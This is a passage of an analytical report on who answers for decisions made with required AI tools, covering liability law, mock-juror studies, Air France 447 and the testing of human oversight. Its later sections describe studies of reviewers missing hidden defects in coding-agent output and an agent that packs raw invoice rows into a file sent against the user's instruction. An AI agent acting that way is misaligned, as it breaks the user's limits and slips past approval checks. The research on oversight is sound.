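In England, liability and accountability often fall on different parties. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS), covers these claims even when staff use AI in ways their employer has not approved. It does not cover the cost of defending criminal charges of gross negligence. Doctors answer separately to the General Medical Council, which licenses them. In 2025, the council received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI, and in the first half of 2026 it received six more, about five doctors, according to Health Service Journal figures that the charity Patient Safety Learning republished. Two of the 2025 complaints led to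 investigations.

### Knowledge, ability and freedom

Many people think the doctor can fairly answer for the decision only if she knew, or could have found out, what was wrong with the advice, had the skill and time to do better, and was free to decide otherwise. On this view, if a required tool takes away any of these conditions, someone else should answer for the decision. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who excused acts that people commit under compulsion or in ignorance.

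Ordinary people seem to judge roughly this way. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US adults to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI. For each party, participants said whether it had helped cause the harm and whether it had an obligation and the capacity to prevent it. They then divided the fault. When two parties had both caused harm unintentionally but differed on the other two factors, the party with more of those factors received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. The study does not show whether people are right to assign fault this way.

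A duty to obey is the only one of the five degrees of requirement that removes freedom almost entirely. If a pilot correctly flies a resolution advisory and the maneuver causes harm, the people who designed the system and wrote the rule are better placed to answer for it. A duty to install a tool leaves freedom intact, and a duty to look at its output may add knowledge. A duty to respond takes time away from the professional's other work. A duty to justify departing from the tool's recommendation leaves the choice open but makes departing harder, and a target backed by the threat of dismissal can leave very little choice. A rule can also let professionals depart from the tool in only one direction. Spanish police can raise VioGén's risk level but can't lower it, so an officer can fairly answer for a level that is too low but not for one that is too high.

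What professionals know and are able to do depends more on the tool and their working conditions than on how strictly they are required to use it. For example, two doctors may both have to justify overriding a score, but one has an hour and can recalculate it by hand, while the other sees only the number and has a minute to decide.

Each condition has exceptions. Ignorance does not excuse a doctor who never read the instructions listing the patients a tool handles badly, though it does if the supplier left that information out. Lack of ability is a weak excuse for someone who offers to do a skilled job. Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English law generally measures a doctor against an ordinarily competent one, whatever the doctor's own experience. But if years of compulsory use have weakened a doctor's skill, the employer that required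 the tool shares the blame for what she can no longer do.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the third condition in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He argued that a person can be responsible for a choice even if something would have stopped them from choosing otherwise, as long as it played no part in the choice. A doctor who studied the patient, agreed with the flag and never considered an override can't excuse herself by citing a rule that would have prevented one. It is hard to tell, though, whether she agreed independently or because of the rule. A professional can also refuse an order, as Adam Hart did in Nevada, but it seems harsh to expect that of someone with only a vague doubt and a job to lose.

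The argument limits blame more than it limits liability. Courts sometimes make employers or manufacturers pay without proof of wrongdoing, because these organizations can insure against the harm or prevent it next time. Explaining a decision requires even less than liability does, since a pilot who had no choice can still tell investigators what happened.

### The crash of Air France 447

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame often lands on the person nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

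One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it.

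The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

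French investigators described a combination of causes, including training and the feedback the crew received from the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, which may have left them with little practice at recovering from a stall.

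Elish accepts that the crew made a fatal error and should have had the knowledge and time to recover, but argues that the pilots received more of the blame than their share of control justified. That is plausible but hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure shares of blame or control, and the evidence is news coverage rather than court rulings.

Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than its operators. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault before the accidents became widely known. Operators therefore seem most likely to become a moral crumple zone when they can see some sign of trouble but are poorly equipped to deal with it, and when the public wants a quick explanation.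 Many people who check required tools are in that position.

### The tool as an excuse

The opposite worry is that professionals use the tool to escape blame. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "blaming the computer" among the barriers to accountability. Judge Hall admitted using a risk score this way, and Kentucky's official recommendation may have similarly protected judges there from blame.

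Companies can use the same excuse. One of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment assigned 65% of the fault for deleted business files to the AI system and saw no reason to blame its developer separately. A company that calls its software autonomous may encourage that view.

Blaming the tool works badly in court, at least for British doctors. Pye (2026), in *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn*, reports that the organizations that defend doctors against claims tell them to treat AI as "just another tool". Whether the excuse is fair depends on how much choice the person had. A case manager who had to keep patients' stays within 1% of a prediction has a much better excuse than a judge who could have set the score aside with a sentence of explanation.

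### Blamed for following and for overriding

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow incorrect AI advice, and for ignoring available information if they reject correct advice. One physician interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric care, said that if a psychiatrist trusted a tool and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others feared the legal risk of departing from a recommendation.

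In principle, liability for negligence depends on whether a decision was reasonable, not whether it turned out well. A doctor could reasonably follow or reject an AI tool's advice and still turn out to be wrong. But a jury hears the case after someone has been harmed, when it knows which choice would have been better, and that knowledge can make a reasonable decision look careless.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

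*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment that analyzed answers from 1,356 US adults. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an AI tool. The tool recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

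Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German courts have no juries in these cases and rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Dose the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
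|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the tool advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the tool's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Higher, as the tool advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Higher, against the tool's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article prints the German doctors' third rating as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07. Comparing rows with the same dose shows how much the tool's agreement raised the rating. Among US adults, the increase was 1.22 points for either dose in 2020 but only 0.42 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that the pattern stayed the same. However, the penalty for overriding the tool shrank by about two-thirds. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

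German doctors rated the higher dose 0.76 points better when the tool had recommended it, while German adults in general rated it almost the same either way. If court experts judge as these doctors did, a German doctor who gives an unusual treatment may be safer from liability when a tool supports it. But the tool's recommendation might sway court experts less, since the doctors in the study came from four academic hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice cases than the experts have.

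Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people gave verdicts in cases involving radiologists. In one of the two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Participants sided with the patient just over 56% of the time when the case did not mention AI, half the time when AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters of the time when AI had found it.

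Information about the tool's mistakes changed some verdicts. In the case where the AI had also missed the bleeding, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third when participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said people often think "AI is magic" and gets everything right.

The same group then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a case in which AI correctly flagged bleeding on a brain scan but the radiologist found none. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, and others read that the radiologist had interpreted it both before and after. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of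 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had interpreted the scan both before and after.

Participants may reasonably have taken the extra reading as a sign of care, although the radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions. A hospital could require a hurried first reading just for legal protection, which would take up radiologists' time without making anyone safer. The AI was right in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether a first reading also protects a radiologist who accepts an AI's wrong all-clear.

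These results suggest how fear of lawsuits could distort decisions. Suppose a doctor disagrees with a tool in 100 cases and is right in 55, and every mistake harms one patient, who sues. Following the tool every time harms 55 patients, and overriding it every time harms 45. If juries find against her in 50% of the cases where she followed bad advice and 75% of those where she rejected good advice, she loses about 28 lawsuits by following the tool and 34 by overriding it. To lose fewer lawsuits, she would follow the tool and harm ten more patients. Overriding it would be legally safer only when she was more than 60% sure it was wrong.

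The pressure to agree with a flag may be even stronger with scans, because accepting a false alarm usually leads to more tests rather than a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that these tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort.

All of these participants read short written cases, without lawyers, opposing experts or discussion with other jurors. None of the experiments varied whether the employer required the doctor to use the tool or to justify overriding it. Jurors might be more lenient toward a doctor who followed bad advice under such a rule, or harsher toward one who broke it. Adding one sentence about the hospital's policy to the same cases would test this.

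### Where the blame on AI goes

Participants in the medical experiments were not asked to divide fault between the doctor and the AI. Nguyen and colleagues did ask participants about the AI's fault, but their cases involved everyday users rather than professionals required to use a tool. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told them that the law can't hold an AI at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed it.

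Three participants initially divided responsibility for a leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The first then moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second spread it among the other three roughly in proportion to their existing shares, which gave the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third reduced the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

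The victim's or user's share rose noticeably in 71 of the 97 cases where participants had blamed the AI. Much of this increase was proportional, as with the second participant. The victim or user received noticeably more than a proportional share in only 26 of 95 cases. The first count is the better measure of unfairness if a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee, and the second is better if the AI's share should be left out of the calculation.

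### Judges and their scores

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Police had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret.

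The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in judging whether he can live safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report must also include warnings that the formula is secret and that the scores are based on group data. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

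The ruling lets the judge disagree with the score and holds the judge responsible for the sentence. The warning gives the judge a reason for caution but doesn't show whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low. As with VioGén, reasons the judge writes after seeing the score may not be independent of it.

China's top court also holds judges responsible for their decisions. Caixin reports that its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature on March 9, 2026, that AI must keep an assistive role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. This follows the Supreme People's Court's 2022 Opinions, under which courts should also explain each tool's capabilities and limits in terms users can easily understand. Such explanations would give judges some of the knowledge they need. But if a judge has to defend a deviation to superiors, as Luo found in some courts,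 making the judge solely responsible creates the mismatch between control and blame that Elish describes.

### When a doctor has to follow AI

English courts judge doctors by the Bolam test of 1957, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. Since the Bolitho case of 1997, a court can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on harm from AI. According to a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Bolam still applies.

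Berz argues that a tool's better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it, partly because a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. On this view, a doctor should have to justify an override only if the tool has regulatory approval, suits the patient, and is endorsed by a body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments for the NHS. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made the recommendation. A doctor who follows an endorsed tool starts with a good defense, but that defense weakens if she ignores the tool's stated limits.

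This is a proposal for how courts should reason, because they have not yet settled the question. The conditions do not include an employer's rule, so a hospital could discipline a doctor for an override that a court would consider reasonable.

NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 article by Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, so the first real cases may be on their way. NHS Resolution advises staff to record their reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. This is fairer than the Home Office's rule for IPIC, which requires an explanation only for rejecting one.

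### Employers, suppliers and regulators

An employer that requires a tool has good reason to answer for it, because it chose the tool, decided how much time staff have to check the output, and can see results across thousands of cases, which an individual doctor often can't. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, after hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time could use the model for years without learning those rates.

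The law already makes employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes. In a Pennsylvania case unrelated to AI, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court made the employer liable for the combined 64%. According to Clyde & Co, NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care when they use AI, which means they can't escape responsibility for a patient's care by handing part of it to someone else. Berz adds that a court may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose records under its control, which gives a hospital a reason to log what its tools advised.

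Suppliers are harder to hold liable. According to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, warns that British law does not clearly treat AI as a product, so clinicians could bear the whole cost of a defective system. Patient Safety Learning reports that the society fears doctors will become a "liability sink". NHS Resolution says a manufacturer may be liable for a malfunction, but it considers claims against the treating organization far more likely. In *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026), the Law Society of Ireland complains that some suppliers also use contracts to limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform. A hospital that signs such a contract and then requires its staff to use the tool has accepted a risk that its staff could not refuse.

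Some laws are moving more responsibility to suppliers. New EU rules apply strict liability to AI products released from December 9, 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. A supplier of a tool that only advises may still argue that the doctor's decision caused the harm. A 2026 Colorado law covers discrimination cases in which automated technology materially influenced an important decision. It divides fault between the developer and the organization using the technology according to how much each contributed.

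Regulators seldom compensate victims, but they can answer for the assumptions behind their approvals. Elish notes that under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure appears to be the pilot's alone. The regulator should have to show that ordinary pilots can take over in that time. Similarly, an agency that approves a medical tool because a doctor will check it should have evidence that doctors catch its mistakes.

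## Designing and testing human oversight

Institutions often justify requiring a tool by saying that a human in the loop must approve each automated decision or can stop it. This justification depends on five assumptions about that person, and earlier findings cast doubt on all of them.

1. *The reviewer notices the tool's errors.* Mammogram readers missed cancers they could usually find when the AI had not marked them.
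2. *The reviewer can judge them.* Health workers in Nigeria picked out a language model's good suggestions only slightly more often than chance would predict.
3. *The reviewer is free to act.* Case managers at naviHealth could lose their jobs for missing a target tied to the software's prediction.
4. *The reviewer acts for the better.* About 90% of the bail judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm they could override.
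5. *The reviewer can be held to account.* News coverage of Air France 447 concentrated on the pilots, although the aircraft's design had made their mistake harder to correct.

Small losses at each step of a review add up. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors. If the reviewer notices something odd in 80% of them, recognizes 80% of those as errors and feels free to reject 80% of the errors she recognizes, she corrects only about 51. She may also reject some correct outputs.

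### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act bases legal duties on several of these premises for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in medicine and public administration. Article 14, reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), requires suppliers to build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of their own tendency toward automation bias.

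Article 26, as Gan and Gan summarize it, requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For certain identification systems, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive that rule for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

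None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

The two articles address noticing, judging and freedom to act, but they don't set the share of errors an overseer has to catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak standard, since the physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse when given flawed advice. Gan and Gan add that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

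Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. In one, an auditor works through a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for hiring software, with questions about who is responsible for oversight and whether overseers are trained well enough to recognize the risks. A company could truthfully answer every question well without knowing whether its recruiters would catch an unfair rejection.

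The other way is to have overseers work with the system for a set time and count how many bad outputs they catch. This measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it takes expertise and money, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first and testing only when it gives no clear answer. This would save money, but a clear answer on the checklist may be wrong about what people catch.

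### Green's case against oversight rules

A more basic objection is that people can't do what these rules expect of them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, another 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

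Green finds a problem with each approach. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Discretion to override an algorithm helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that their overrides often make decisions worse. None of the seven documents that require meaningful involvement defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm and avoid relying on it. But Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

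The second part of the objection is that an ineffective rule can still make a bad tool look safe. Police in Detroit arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them such a tool. Police in London, who did not have to follow their facial recognition system, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

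Green also sees a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling on Eric Loomis. The court allowed judges to use risk scores, which can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because it would have been the same without a score.

Much of this evidence comes from oversight that nobody had carefully designed or tested, so it doesn't show that better arrangements would also fail. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that oversight works when the overseer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, control over her own actions and the intention to do the job properly. A broken stop button takes away her power to change the outcome, and exhaustion can weaken her control over her own actions.

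Green accepts that research could improve oversight, but doubts that it can remove the difficulty Bainbridge described. A person has to check software that an agency adopted because it predicts better than people do. Green adds that perfect checking wouldn't justify a tool that is unjust even when it is accurate. Green wants agencies to prove that people can oversee a tool before adopting it, and the defenders of oversight also think it works only under certain conditions. The two sides still disagree about how often an organization could pass an honest test of whether its people can oversee a tool.

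### Planting errors to see who notices

An organization can plant errors to test whether its reviewers notice them. Software at airports inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. A hospital could similarly show a doctor a wrong AI output for a case whose answer it already knows, then withdraw the output before it affects a patient. It should also record how the doctor responds to correct outputs, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

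Seeded errors might also make reviewers more alert, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The reviewer in an earlier example had 60 errors among her 12,000 cases a year, or one in 200. Adding one seeded error per working day would add 240 cases a year and raise the error rate to one in 41. Reviewing the extra cases would take her almost five days a year. But errors would still be rare, so the effect on her attention could be small.

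Some evidence comes from people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or sending messages, with little supervision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks and required them to use a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers arranged for the agent's code to pass the automatic checks but break a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

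Reviewers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor substitute for testing them. Better programmers did better at the task, but people who often used AI agents did no better than others.

Feedback may have helped participants. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, and success with hidden defects rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Because everyone received this feedback, practice could explain the improvement just as well. Participants' confidence stayed high in the second round.

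Any boost to alertness may also fade quickly. In some tasks the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks in the two groups differed. Overall, people were no better at catching hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, one planted error a day would keep a reviewer alert for only a small part of the day.

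The kinds of errors an employer plants matter as much as the number. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 75% of attempts at the easiest task and 8% at the hardest, so an employer who planted only easy errors would overestimate how well its staff catch errors. Gan and Gan similarly note that such a test measures detection only for the kinds of error it includes, so an employer should first decide which errors it most needs people to catch.

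### Thirty catches out of thirty

A perfect test score doesn't rule out a serious weakness. If a hospital plants 30 errors over several months and a doctor catches them all, her true miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

If a doctor catches all 30 errors that a hospital plants to test her, she could still have a substantial miss rate. If she missed 10% of errors, her chance of catching 30 in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At a miss rate of about 9.5%, the chance would be 5%, so the hospital can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives a quick approximation of this limit, which is 10% here. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the doctor would have to catch about 300 errors in a row. If she met 60 real errors a year, a miss rate of 9.5% would let through nearly six of them.

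Combining results from several doctors helps a hospital estimate their average miss rate, but it can hide differences between them. If ten doctors each catch 30 out of 30 errors, the hospital can be confident that their average miss rate is below 1%. But the results could look the same if nine of them never miss an error and the tenth misses 9.5%.

The test also needs many correct outputs. Gan and Gan calculate that, for a reviewer who rarely rejects correct work, increasing the correct cases from 100 to 400 while keeping 100 wrong ones makes the measurement of her skill about a third more precise. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often she rejects correct work.

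### Judging the case before the advice

A reviewer needs her own view of the case to judge whether the tool is wrong. Software can ask for her answer before showing the tool's advice. The trial of this order among US physicians found no clear gain in final accuracy, but the first answers showed how the advice had changed their decisions. Answering first also gives the doctor practice without the tool and gives her employer a record of her unaided performance. These benefits would disappear if she learned to enter any answer just to reach the advice, so the employer has to score the first answers.

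Someone who approves an agent's actions has no diagnosis to write down first, but she needs to know what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't reveal that the file contains raw invoice rows.

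The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
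| The same facts, organized to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more of the facts. Organizing the facts may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance (an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so reviewers also had more reason for suspicion than they would at work.

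A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new interface helped them find errors faster and increased their confidence, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An employer choosing between displays should therefore compare the errors people catch with each one, not which one they prefer.

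### Time and authority to disagree

Disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time went into repairing the code rather than finding the fault. An employer who based a quota on the 5.8-minute average would expect about 83 tasks in eight hours, but someone averaging 10.8 minutes would finish about 44. It would be fairer to base the quota on how long reviewers take on cases with known errors.

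When approval requests come too often, people may turn the safeguard off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on a setting that approves everything. Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. The analysis covers only reported problems, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

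Repeated approval is also poor evidence that people trust a system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A manager who took these approvals as a sign of trust might remove the few checks that people still had time to make.

Staff who have the authority to override a tool must be able to use it in practice. A hospital could promise in writing that no one will be disciplined for a reasonable override, let reviewers put a case on hold, and name a colleague who can settle disputes quickly. It should also drop any target for how often staff agree with the tool. The evidence for these measures is indirect. The nurse at UC Davis feared discipline that the hospital said it would not have imposed, and prescribers in Philadelphia gave up most orders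 when they had to phone the pharmacy to continue. In a trial, researchers could give reviewers the same cases and tool, vary the time limit or the protection for overrides, and count the errors reviewers corrected and the ones they introduced.

### Reasons for agreeing, and audits of both

Whether reviewers improve decisions depends partly on which choice takes less paperwork. The Home Office's rule for IPIC, for example, makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. An employer can remove that incentive by asking for a reason in both cases, perhaps for a random tenth of decisions to limit the burden. The caseworker in the earlier example, who reviews 60 recommendations a day and takes two minutes to write a note, would then spend about 12 minutes a day writing six notes, however many recommendations she rejected. If she had to write notes only for rejections, rejecting half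 the recommendations would add an hour of writing to her day.

There is little evidence that requiring written reasons for overrides improves decisions, and Green lists this requirement among the measures researchers still need to evaluate. Pharmacists who had to give a reason for overriding a drug alert mostly clicked the same button. A reason is useful mainly if an auditor reads it and checks the case.

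Audits also have to cover the recommendations that reviewers accept. Suppose a reviewer accepts 950 of a tool's recommendations, 19 of them wrongly, and overrides 50, 20 of them wrongly. An auditor who examines every override but no acceptances will find the 20 wrong overrides and miss all 19 wrong acceptances. A random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would contain about two of those 19, which would alert the employer to the problem. The auditor should judge each case before learning what the tool advised or what the reviewer decided, because otherwise the auditor could repeat the reviewer's mistake.

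Research on code review shows that everyday records can't replace such an audit. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who, over about seven months, repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents from 2025, such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last.

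The reviewers may have stopped looking carefully, or the agents' code may have improved and needed fewer comments. Approvals of human-written code did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience rather than simply with the date. This is some evidence that better code was not the whole explanation, because it should have raised approvals among new and experienced reviewers alike. But neither analysis measured code quality. If an independent expert had checked a random sample of approved code from each period, a rising share of faulty code would have suggested careless review.

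Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, inspecting long runs of approvals a second time, and showing reviewers both how their approval rate has changed and which defects surfaced later. Showing both gives reviewers something to learn from, whereas a warning about the approval rate alone might just make them reject more.

Accountability also requires the employer to audit its tool. Gan and Gan recommend scoring the tool by itself on the same cases that reviewers decided with it. If the tool would have made fewer errors alone, the review is doing harm, and the managers who designed the process should answer for that. If the tool's own score falls after an update, the supplier owes an explanation too.

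### Rules on minimum practice

Reviewers can lose the ability to judge a tool's output if they never do the task themselves. Some safety regulators try to prevent this by setting a minimum amount of practice.

A licensed operator at a US nuclear reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep active status. Those who work fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. An American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they are flying. Gan and Gan describe both rules in their paper on how organizations maintain checking skill.

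Regulators have been less strict about flying by hand. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and normal service, because constant use of automation doesn't reinforce the skill. Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who train to use automation also stay proficient at flying by hand. The FAA also lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

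European guidance is also voluntary. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, did not consider the concern serious enough for a mandatory safety directive. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, revised in June 2025, encourages airlines to make room for manual flying in training and, when feasible, on normal flights. Airlines should choose suitable occasions based on factors such as weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. The bulletin notes that the FAA's 2022 guidance suggests extensive manual flying may be possible in normal operations, and the bulletin calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first.

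EASA also wants airlines to use flight data to monitor how manual flying affects precision. That would provide the information the American auditor found missing. But pilots may avoid manual flying if they think the data will count against them. An airline could reduce this risk by using the data to plan training and not to discipline pilots.

A count of shifts or landings doesn't show how well someone performed, or whether the practice covered the skill they will need. A reactor operator can work seven shifts without facing an emergency, so the US rules also require an annual operating test and yearly practice of specified abnormal events. A pilot can make three smooth landings and still struggle to navigate without the flight computer, the kind of task Casner's pilots had the most trouble with. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer growths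 than before.

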